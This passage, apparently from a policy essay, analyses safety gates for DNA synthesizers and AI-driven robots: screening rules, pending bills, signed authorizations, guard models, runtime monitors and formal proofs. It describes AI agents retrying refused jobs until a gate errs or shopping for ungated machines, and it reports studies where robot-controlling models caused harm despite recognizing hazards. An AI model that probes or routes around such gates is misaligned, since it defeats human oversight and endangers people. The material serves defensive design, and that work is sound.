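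A machine that runs only approved jobs will still make a dangerous sequence if the screener approves it. Suppose a million jobs include 100 that would make something dangerous, of which 90 resemble an item on the list and 10 do not. A screener with the median sensitivity in NIST's monthly exercise, 96.75 percent, would stop about 87 of the 90 and authorize the other 3, along with all 10 that resemble nothing on the list. The machines would then make 13 dangerous sequences, each with a valid authorization. If the screener caught all 90, the machines would still make the other 10.

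The machine refuses jobs by default, but it still runs any harmful job that the recognizer misses. The default adds protection against jobs that no screener examined. Some of the companies in NIST's ordering exercise may have shipped DNA without screening it. Under the benchtop rule, the machine refuses an unscreened job, so the failure to screen is visible, which is the kind of mistake Saltzer and Schroeder preferred. A screener's failure to recognize a harmful sequence it has examined remains invisible.

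### When the machine is offline

A machine that runs only approved jobs must have a way to get each job authorized. If a screening service is available 99.5 percent of the time, it is down for about 44 hours a year, and every machine that depends on it is idle for those hours. Some laboratories keep equipment off the internet to protect trade secrets or patient data, so that equipment cannot request authorization online.

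A synthesizer can check a digital signature offline, using only the screener's public key. A user could submit the sequence from another computer, receive a signed authorization and carry both to the synthesizer on a memory stick. The sequence still has to leave the laboratory unless the screener uses a private matching method like SecureDNA's. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* favours cryptographic screening even for machines with no network connection.

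An offline machine could instead run its own copy of the screener, but then every laboratory with such a machine would hold the list, and the list would slowly go out of date. NIST could set an expiry date after which the copy stops authorizing jobs. If the copy lasts 30 days, no machine will use a list more than a month old. The laboratory would have to install an update each month or stop work, which seems reasonable for a DNA synthesizer but would be excessive for a hobbyist's printer.

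### Criticisms, and the bills before Congress

Biosecurity specialists have mostly welcomed NSTM-6 as a start. Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science*, according to 王's summary, that moving from voluntary to verified screening is real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make misuse harder.

Esvelt and NTI object that the policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It encourages screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for achieving this. Suppliers with customers inside and outside the policy's scope may decide to screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and according to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

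The rule covers new benchtop machines, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the ones already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them. How much this matters depends on how quickly owners replace their machines. If they replace 10 percent of the remaining old machines each year, 59 percent will still be in use after five years. If buy-backs raised that rate to 25 percent, only 24 percent would remain. The age of the machines also matters. IFP describes several manufacturers whose devices make sequences shorter than 80 letters, and it expects a future generation that makes whole genes to be the greater concern. The rule is early enough to cover that generation if Congress or the agencies extend it beyond federal grantees.

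Esvelt also criticized the 50-letter threshold. A lower one would cause more false alarms, because harmless organisms share short stretches of DNA with dangerous ones, and the shorter the stretch, the more often this happens. Some matches would also occur by chance. A list totalling 100 million letters would contain an exact match for about one in eleven random 15-letter sequences, whereas a chance match at 50 letters is practically impossible. Two of the four screeners that Horvitz and colleagues tested handled 50-letter fragments well without further changes, so existing software can at least meet this threshold. NIST should test shorter lengths regularly and lower the threshold when screeners can handle them without many more false alarms.

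Funding may be the most immediate problem. The policy gives NIST most of the work, but makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy said that NIST must do a great deal in a short time and may not get the money. Esvelt also expects a heavy load on universities' biosafety officers. A funding shortage is more serious under a rule that refuses by default, because if NIST has not verified any screeners by the deadline, none can authorize jobs and new machines would have to refuse them all. A safer timetable would start the benchtop rule a fixed number of months after NIST has verified several competing screeners.

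Several bills would put screening on a firmer footing:

- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every provider that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial testing. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article, considers this a comprehensive approach.
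- The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would make screening mandatory and limit federal agencies to verified providers.
- The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 3029, would have NIST develop technical standards for accuracy and operational security. Its text as introduced, on congress.wiki, would set aside $5 million a year for NIST's work from fiscal 2026 to 2030. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.
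- H.R. 10197 concerns DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", a legal basis that reaches private buyers. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that members of both parties introduced it on 31 August and that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

NTI wants Congress to combine H.R. 10197 with S. 3741, a bipartisan Senate bill, and pass the result early in the next Congress. The combined law would cover all suppliers and require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. It would also authorize NIST to test screeners on AI-designed sequences. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

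The idea has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signers of a June open letter, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of congressional gridlock and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it. Capture is a real danger when the companies asking for a law would also sell the screening it requires.

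A statute would last longer than NSTM-6, which a later administration can revise, but it would not apply abroad, a limit Gronvall also raised. Hopkins suggests that US requirements could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to screen. That seems likely for large exporters but much less likely for suppliers that sell only in their own country.

These changes would extend the same check to more orders and test it more often, but none of them would let a screener recognize a harmful sequence unlike anything on its list.

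### A synthesizer that runs only signed sequences

Omohundro proposes a stricter rule, under which a synthesizer makes only sequences that an official database or committee has signed as safe. As under NSTM-6, the machine would check for a valid approval and refuse the job without one. But Omohundro's committee would sign only after finding positive evidence of safety, whereas a screener signs when it finds no sign of danger.

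| Job | New machine under NSTM-6 | Machine that runs only signed sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Listed toxin gene | Refuses it unless someone clears the flag | Refuses it unless the committee grants an exception |
| Familiar harmless gene | Runs it | Runs it, if the database includes it |
| Harmless enzyme designed today | Runs it after the screener finds no match | Refuses it until the committee signs |
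| Harmful protein unlike anything listed | Runs it | Refuses it, unless the committee signs by mistake |
| Any job whose approval has not arrived | Refuses it | Refuses it |

The fourth row shows the reason to want a signed list, and the third row shows its drawback. That drawback would be serious in research, where people order sequences because nobody has made them before. There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 letters. A database of a billion signed sequences would cover roughly one in 10²¹ of them, so it could include the genes that laboratories use often but very little of what they might design next.

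New designs would therefore go to the committee. If its members spent 15 minutes on each of the roughly 40,000 AI-generated enzymes in the larger NIST-supported study, they would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time, before the machine made anything. A project with ten rounds of design, each followed by a week of laboratory work, would also take twice as long if every round waited a week for signatures. Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030 include low cost and little friction for legitimate customers, and this arrangement would meet neither.

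A committee could save time by signing a description that covers many sequences, such as "this enzyme with up to ten of its amino acids changed". For a protein of 300 amino acids, one signature would cover about 10³¹ variants. But the committee would be judging by resemblance, as a screener does, and some variants might be unsafe even if the original is safe. The committee would need evidence about which changes affect safety, and for most proteins little of it exists.

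It could also delegate routine decisions to software that signs the sequences it can classify with confidence and sends the rest to people. Such software would resemble the function-predicting screener that Abel and colleagues propose. The practical choice is how much uncertainty to allow before a sequence must go to a person. A regulator can tighten that limit gradually, and could monitor how many orders wait and for how long.

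Signed lists already suit some laboratories. A hospital that makes the same few diagnostic sequences every week would rarely have a job refused, and its synthesizer could store the list and stay offline. Laboratories that design new proteins need a more flexible mode. Manufacturers could sell one machine with both modes and let institutions lock their synthesizers to the signed list for routine work.

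### Who approves a new sequence

Approval involves two decisions, and a single committee may not be able to make both well. The first is whether a sequence is safe enough for any customer, which requires knowledge of biology and should have the same answer everywhere. The second is whether a particular laboratory should have a dangerous sequence, for example to develop a treatment. That requires knowledge of the laboratory, its staff and its safety equipment, which a national office would have to collect from a distance.

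It would make sense for a national body to decide which sequences need special permission, and for biosafety officers to confirm that the laboratory is fit to handle them. The machine would require a signature from each for the most dangerous sequences. An institution has an interest in its own research going ahead, so its officer should not be able to approve such an order alone.

Reviewers also need protection from being blamed more for harmful approvals than for harmful refusals. If a committee signs something that later causes harm, everyone will learn of it, but the loss from refusing a useful vaccine component may never become public, so careful reviewers will refuse too often. The committee could publish how many requests it receives and refuses and how long applicants wait, and a separate panel could re-examine a sample of refusals each year.

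International sales also make it harder to decide whose approvals a machine should accept. Hopkins notes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. If a machine accepts approvals from every participating country, its safety depends on the least careful of them. If it accepts only one country's approvals, researchers elsewhere need a foreign government's permission to work. A shared minimum standard with outside testing of each approver seems the best compromise, and Hopkins recommends aligning with ISO standards.

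### Marks that show where a design came from

Information about how a sequence was designed would help in screening it. NTI describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's hidden mark for AI-generated proteins, which could supply some of that information.

Hidden marks of this general type are often statistical. At many positions in a protein, two amino acids may do about equally well. Suppose there are 100 such positions, and a secret key selects one option at each. An unmarked protein would agree with the key at about 50 positions, by chance. If the design software follows the key 80 percent of the time, a marked protein will agree at about 80. A detector that reports a mark at 70 or more agreements would find over 99 percent of marked proteins, and wrongly report a mark in about 1 of every 25,000 unmarked ones. (These figures illustrate the principle and are not results for SynthID Bio.)

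A mark is evidence that a particular design system, or someone with its key, produced the sequence. The DNA company could ask the developer what safeguards the system has, and perhaps whether its records match the customer's account. But a mark doesn't show what the protein does, who is ordering it or why. A system with weak safeguards can mark a harmful design as reliably as a harmless one.

A synthesizer also could not require the mark before running a job. That would stop most ordinary biology, because natural genes have no mark, and neither do proteins that people designed by hand or with other software.

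The mark may be more useful for deciding which orders need extra screening. Similarity screening is weakest on AI-designed proteins, so a company could also run marked sequences through a model that predicts function. This should happen automatically and add little delay. If marked orders regularly waited for human review, researchers who chose responsible software would get slower service than everyone else, and some would switch software.

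### Keys, changes and appeals

Any device that runs only signed jobs depends on the signing keys staying secret. Someone with a screener's private key could authorize anything, and the machines could not detect it. The approving office should therefore keep the key in dedicated hardware that signs without revealing it, and split the key among several offices for the most dangerous items. Suppose three offices each hold a key, a signature needs any two, and each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two keys that year is about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The machines can also keep working if one office is closed. The risk is higher if all three offices use the same software, because one flaw could expose every key.

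Each authorization should identify the exact sequence, the machine and an expiry date, so that the checker can confirm it belongs to the job. The machine needs only public keys for this check, so it holds no signing secret for a thief to steal, but its hardware must prevent anyone from replacing those keys or the checker. Inspectors can also compare the machine's log with the screener's records, since every completed job should have an authorization. IFP also proposes screening for reagents, the chemicals that synthesizers consume. Sellers could notice a laboratory that used far more than its approved jobs required.

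The eight years of records that NSTM-6 requires would help investigators establish who was responsible for an incident. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats such attribution as a deterrent in its own right.

An approver must also be able to withdraw an approval if someone steals a key or biologists learn that a signed sequence is dangerous. Connected machines can check a list of withdrawals before each job, but approvals for offline machines need to expire quickly because those machines won't see the list. If approvals expire after 30 days, a mistaken one can be used for at most 30 days after the approver discovers the error. Withdrawing a stolen key is more disruptive because it cancels every approval made with that key, including the legitimate ones. Approvers should therefore change keys often to limit how many jobs they would have to approve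 again.

The signature method will probably need replacing during a machine's life. Cryptographers have retired methods before, and a large enough quantum computer would break many of those in common use. A synthesizer sold in 2027 may still be working in 2040. Its manufacturer has to be able to install a new method, but the machine will accept an update only if it can verify who sent it, which it would normally do with the old method. One solution is to build in two unrelated signature methods from the beginning and require both for updates. If one is broken, the other still prevents forged updates while the manufacturer replaces it. The standard should also specify who can issue updates if the manufacturer closes.

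Appeals matter more under NSTM-6 than they would for a printer, because verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Dangerous orders are rare, so most reports will concern legitimate work. The policy has suppliers report the concerns they can't resolve, and NIST will standardize reporting timelines and procedures. Those procedures should distinguish an automatic match from a suspicion a person has examined, and require a correction to the original report when a researcher shows that the flag was a mistake. Otherwise a laboratory could win its appeal and receive its DNA while the first report stayed on file without explanation.

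## Choosing a gate for machines driven by AI

An AI system can design an object, write the instructions for making it, or control a robot directly. The machine then receives more commands than a person would send, and more of them are new. A system that keeps trying until something works may also find a command that the gate wrongly accepts. These changes affect recognizers, human approvals and proofs differently.

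### More commands, more new ones and repeated attempts

The earlier illustration had a million print jobs, 100 of them forbidden, and a recognizer that wrongly refused 1 percent of the rest. Suppose AI design tools multiply the legitimate jobs by ten while the forbidden ones stay at 100. The number of misses doesn't change, but false alarms rise from about 10,000 to about 100,000, and fewer than one refusal in a thousand is correct. At 15 minutes per refusal, human review would take about 25,000 hours instead of 2,500.

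New commands cause a different problem for each kind of gate. A recognizer's real miss rate depends more and more on designs it was never tested on. A gate that needs human approval holds new commands in a queue, and an AI system can add commands much faster than reviewers can check them. A gate that checks proofs handles new commands best, provided the AI that writes a command can also write its proof.

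Repeated attempts widen the difference. If a recognizer has a 5 percent chance of missing each version of a forbidden job, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 50 percent after 14 versions and about 90 percent after 45. Real versions resemble each other, so these figures probably overstate the danger. A tester should still report the recognizer's failure rate over a long series of attempts as well as on a single attempt. The gate could also require a person's approval after several refusals from the same source.

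Repeated attempts by an AI do much less harm against a proof checker, because an invalid proof fails every time. The AI can succeed only with a command that obeys the rule. But if the rule or the world model has a gap, the AI may still find a harmful command that obeys the rule.

A command can be dangerous even when no one intends harm. *Safe-SDL* (2026) examines laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, and notes that a language model can write a protocol in valid form that would produce a toxic by-product or make two machines collide. Traditional laboratory safety also assumes that someone is in the room, such as a chemist who recognizes the first signs of a reaction running out of control. In an automated laboratory, the gate may have to catch some of the problems that person would have noticed.

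### Models that judge what a robot is about to do

A *guard model* is an AI model that classifies a proposed action as dangerous or not. It works like a recognizer but uses knowledge about the world learned in training instead of a list. This suits robots because the same instruction can be harmless in one room and dangerous in another.

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models notice such dangers while controlling a simulated robot arm. They built 91 household scenes where following the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave door with a cat in the way, and 12 similar scenes with no hazard. None of the hazardous tasks could be completed safely, so the right response to each was to decline. The simulator recorded whether harm occurred.

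When the researchers only asked whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve models answered yes for more than 87 percent of the hazardous ones. But when the models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70 percent of attempts. In about half of the harmful attempts, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that closing the microwave near the cat was risky, but when it controlled the arm, it hit the cat after planning to keep clear of it.

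A robot's own model can therefore be a poor gate even when it has the knowledge to recognize a danger. A separate model with no task to finish might use that knowledge better, but it still wouldn't prevent accidents like the one with GPT-6 Astra, where a careful plan was carried out with a careless movement.

Chang and colleagues also tested models that turn camera images directly into robot arm movements. These models almost never refused, and they caused little harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. Further training on harmless demonstrations made them better at safe tasks, but they also caused more harm. A low harm count can simply mean that the robot is incompetent, so a standard should require testers to report how many safe tasks it completes.

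Separate guard models have their own weakness, false alarms. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGuard*, collected 329 real photographs, mostly from homes and laboratories, and paired each with an action a robot might take. In one type of scene, a plant stands above a power strip. Watering the plant is risky, but moving the power strip away is not, so the guard has to judge the action and the scene together.

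Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrongly flagged 83.3 percent of the harmless cases. At that rate, a robot that took 200 harmless steps a day would stop needlessly about 167 times. Ordinary rooms should cause fewer false alarms, because many of the harmless test cases had a hazard in view. On a balanced sample, where guessing would score about 50 percent, people judged 85.6 percent of cases correctly, GPT-5.1 judged 55.5 percent and Choi and colleagues' own small guard models 50.5 percent. The general-purpose models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a developer who claims this should publish the false-alarm rate along with the catch rate.

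The study also measured how a guard's explanation affects the precautions chosen by a robot's planning model. The planner chose a suitable precaution 90.4 percent of the time when the guard correctly identified both the hazard and the type of risk, and 28.4 percent of the time when the guard got both wrong. A gate for robots should therefore give a specific reason when it refuses, and testers should check whether the reason is right.

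Guard models are also too slow to supervise a moving machine. Choi and colleagues' two models took 0.5 and 0.7 seconds per judgement. A tool moving at 200 millimetres a second covers more than 100 millimetres in that time, and in the earlier braking example the barrier was only 40 millimetres away. A guard model can check a step of a plan before the robot starts it, but something much faster has to supervise the movement.

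### Letting the gate ask a person

A gate that can only run or refuse a command must do one or the other even when the right choice is unclear. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a gate that can also ask a question, and calculates when to ask based on how serious each mistake would be.

Derner gives running an unsafe instruction a cost of 20 and refusing a clear, safe one a cost of 4. Asking costs 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe, because a person who insists may talk the robot into it. Suppose the gate believes that an instruction is clear with probability p and unsafe with probability 1 − p. The expected costs are

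- run: 20(1 − p)
- ask: p + 2(1 − p)
- refuse: 4p

To minimize the expected penalty, the gate runs the command when p is above 18/19 (about 95 percent), refuses it when p is below 40 percent, and asks when p is in between. If the penalty for an unsafe action were 100, p would need to be about 99 percent before the gate ran the command. The full method also covers ambiguous instructions and ones that the robot can't carry out.

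These costs express a preference, so a regulator could set them openly and let people debate them, which is easier than debating a threshold inside an AI model. However, the calculation is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. Derner estimates them by repeatedly questioning a language model about each instruction and correcting its answers against known examples, which takes eleven model responses per decision.

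Derner fitted the gate on household instructions and then tested it unchanged on a production cell, a mobile robot and an outside benchmark. The gate allowed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On household tasks, its average penalty for mistakes was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. In the other settings, its penalty was significantly lower in about half the comparisons and never significantly higher. These results are encouraging, but a gate with a true failure rate of 2 percent would still show no failures in 142 instructions about 6 percent of the time. The gate also judged written descriptions of scenes, so the test didn't include hazards a camera might miss.

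If an AI system sends the instruction, the robot's question must go to a person, because otherwise the AI could approve its own request. The number of questions limits how many robots one person can oversee. If each robot receives 500 instructions a day and asks about 2 percent of them, someone responsible for 20 robots must answer 200 questions a day.

### Monitors that enforce written limits

A *runtime monitor* checks each action against written rules while the machine works. It resembles the gates that check commands against a safety rule, but nobody has to prove anything about the whole job in advance, because the monitor can read the machine's current state and stop the next action.

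Most laboratories already have rules written for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to translate these rules into a form that software can enforce. Each translated rule records the substances involved, the actions it covers, the condition to check and how the monitoring software should respond. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. Before the robot pours either chemical, the software checks what the destination container holds and blocks the action if the two would mix.

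The researchers tested the monitors on 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones.

| How the rules were translated | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | Safe scenarios wrongly flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| AI translation | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translation, checked by people | 54 | 4 |

Even with correct translations, the monitors missed 16 unsafe scenarios because the system lacked the types of rules needed to catch them, such as one that tracks heat from a reaction. They missed 13 more when AI did the translation. These failures are easier to fix than a guard model's, because an engineer can see which rule was missing or wrong and add or correct it. But the monitors also flagged 4 of 30 safe scenarios. That is a high rate of false alarms for rules that people have checked, and it suggests that some rules are too broad.

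In ordinary simulated tasks, the monitors intervened at most 0.5 percent of the time and didn't reduce the robot's success. In a harder pouring test with a weak controller, the full system raised the success rate from 10 to 40 percent and cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. The most useful single component was a filter that limits speed, joint angles and where the arm may go. This fits the general pattern that motion limits are the easiest safety rules to write precisely.

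All of this took place in simulation, where the monitor has exact data on each container's contents and temperature. In a real laboratory, that information has to come from sensors and records, and even a perfectly translated rule would fail if a bottle were mislabelled. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of AI models' safety reasoning in laboratories, also stresses that a laboratory robot needs both chemical knowledge and accurate perception.

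Some systems combine guard models and written rules. *RoboSafe* (2025) expresses safety checks as executable logic, and refused about 90 percent of instructions that were dangerous only because of their context. Every system in that study had more difficulty with long tasks in which the order of steps matters.

### Proofs have become much cheaper

Until recently, the usual objection to requiring proofs was that they took too much work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines of code per person per year.

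Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specializes in formal verification. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

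The two projects proved different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover 239 small test programs that use the libraries. The proofs show that, on a modelled computer, each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes. A program can meet that standard and still give wrong answers. Even so, human labour alone could not have produced proofs for 123 libraries in one project.

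This kind of proof could apply directly to a gate. A printer's gate reads files from strangers, and a file that crashed it might stop the printer or, in a badly designed machine, let the job through unchecked. A proof that the gate never crashes on files below a certain size would remove that danger if the gate also rejected larger files.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. Success rates needn't be high either, since failed attempts use only computing time. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI had written both code and a valid proof for 82 percent of test problems in one programming language, 44 percent in a second and 27 percent in a third.

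### What cheap proofs leave undone

Someone still has to write the right rule. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to specifying what a system should do and choosing how to model it.

In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude could prove results from a cryptography paper only after the team had definitions and statements that people could compare with the paper by hand. Producing these was the main human bottleneck, and most of the time went into making Claude's definitions clear enough to audit. For a robot, the equivalent would be a definition of "person in the work area" that an engineer, a safety inspector and the people who work there could all read and correct. If AI drafts the definition, the AI that must later obey it shouldn't be the only reviewer.

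Someone also has to check the world model against the real machine. Measuring how quickly a tool brakes, for example, still takes a technician, a test load and time, and this work has not become easier as fast as producing proofs has.

The device needs protection too. In an American military research programme, expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and software components with proofs, such as seL4, withstood them. That is good evidence that proofs can improve the security of a physical machine. But Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, accepts that a device is much harder to secure when an adversary possesses it, because the adversary can probe and alter the hardware. A large data centre has guards and fences that a home printer lacks, so a company that runs machines for remote customers can protect its gate better than a manufacturer that sells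 them to the public.

The largest public effort in this area, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024, has recently changed direction. ARIA wanted to show that powerful AI could work in critical settings under mathematical safety guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that such AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now gives the programme's budget as £59 million.

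In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialized AI into general tools for modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) had already said it expected AI developers to produce many of the needed capabilities anyway. The agency also dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical machines, and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

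The change is a setback for anyone who hoped to copy a tested design for a machine gate from the programme. Neither the plan nor the programme page reports error rates for a gate on a physical device. Existing projects on physical systems will continue to their scheduled end, though. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and doesn't claim that machine gates failed. Ammann also expects that as proofs multiply, trust will depend increasingly on their specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding better ways for people to audit them.

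### Four jobs compared

The right gate depends on what people can write down. The table compares four jobs, whether a person or an AI system sends them.

| Job | Can someone list what is forbidden? | Can someone write down what is safe? | Gate that fits | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote image | Yes. There are few designs, and the issuer can mark them | Not for images in general, and there is little need | Recognizer | Shops and banks find the counterfeit |
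| Gun part | Only known designs and close copies | No. Its use depends on what people assemble it with | Recognizer aimed at known designs, with quick appeals | Police may recover a gun months later. A wrongly refused owner complains at once |
| DNA sequence | Known dangers and close variants | Only for sequences that experts have examined | Machine that runs only jobs a verified screener has approved, with human review of doubtful ones | Perhaps not until someone is harmed, so regular tests have to look for misses |
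| Robot motion | Not usefully, since the danger depends on the surroundings | Yes for speed, reach and distance, but not for "harm nobody" | Runtime monitor or proof for the limits, and a guard model for the task | A collision, a near miss or a needless stop, which sensors can record |

AI makes the least difference to recognizing counterfeit banknotes, because a counterfeit still has to look like a banknote. But AI can propose unfamiliar designs for gun parts and proteins, including the redesigned proteins that DNA screeners at first failed to recognize.

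Robot motion benefits most from easier proofs, because people can already write useful limits and require an AI controller to respect them. The stopping-distance rule applies whether a slicer, a person or an AI chose the speed. But no limit on motion would stop a robot from slowly and carefully placing medicine within a child's reach. In poisoning scenes like this, the models Chang and colleagues tested caused the hazard in 61.1 percent of attempts. Preventing it requires judging the task, so the last row needs two gates.

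The final column matters for deciding how much testing to require. Robot gates fail often and visibly enough for a manufacturer to learn from its own logs, but DNA screeners do not.

### Layering the two

A recognizer and a rule-based gate fail for different reasons, so using both can catch more than either alone. Suppose each misses 20 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent and either can stop the machine, only 4 percent get through. But false alarms add up. If each wrongly stops 5 percent of harmless actions, the pair will stop nearly 10 percent.

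The guard and the model that controls the robot may not make mistakes independently. If the guard is a copy of that model, it may overlook the same cat. A standard could require the guard to come from a different developer, but models trained on similar data may still share blind spots. Testers should therefore measure the combined miss rate directly. Two checks of different kinds, such as a guard model and a speed limit, are safer than two guard models, because the speed limit doesn't depend on whether any model noticed the cat.

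Each layer should be able to block an action, and no layer should be able to override another's block. Otherwise, an AI controller could get a guard model to waive a speed limit. The guard model should check the plan before work starts, and the monitor should check each command last, just before it reaches the motors, so that nothing can change the command afterward.

For systems that control physical processes, Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with guarantees that cover all three together. If the monitor blocks an action while a laboratory robot is heating a flask, the backup could turn off the heat, lower the flask and wait for a person. The backup can be much simpler than the main controller, so engineers have a better chance of proving that it works.

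On a printer, the two layers could be a proof of safe movement and a recognizer for gun parts. The manufacturer should describe the two results separately, so buyers don't assume the movement proof also applies to the printed object.

### Machines outside any mandate

Every mandate leaves some machines out, including those sold before the law, built at home or located in other countries. AI makes these gaps easier to exploit. A person whose job is refused may give up, but an AI agent could send the same request to dozens of suppliers within minutes. Even if 90 percent of machines have a gate, an agent that keeps trying machines until one accepts the job will almost certainly find one without a gate.

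A second check could be built into the AI system, where it would apply whichever machine received the job. AI companies can refuse to design forbidden objects and keep records when an agent meets a series of refusals. But people can run openly available models without any such check. ARIA gave the open availability of risky AI as one reason for changing its programme. Omohundro suggests that makers of drones and robots could refuse control by any AI that lacks a reliable record of its origin. That would help with new machines, but a record of the AI's origin doesn't show that a command is safe.

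The owner's interests may matter more than the legal mandate. A robot's speed limit protects the people who work beside it, so an employer has good reason to install one and keep it working even where no law requires it. A gun-part recognizer protects strangers and can only inconvenience the printer's owner, so gates of this kind depend much more on wide legal coverage and tamper-resistant hardware. For machines without a working gate, the useful measures don't involve the machine, such as police work, medical preparedness and controls on materials.
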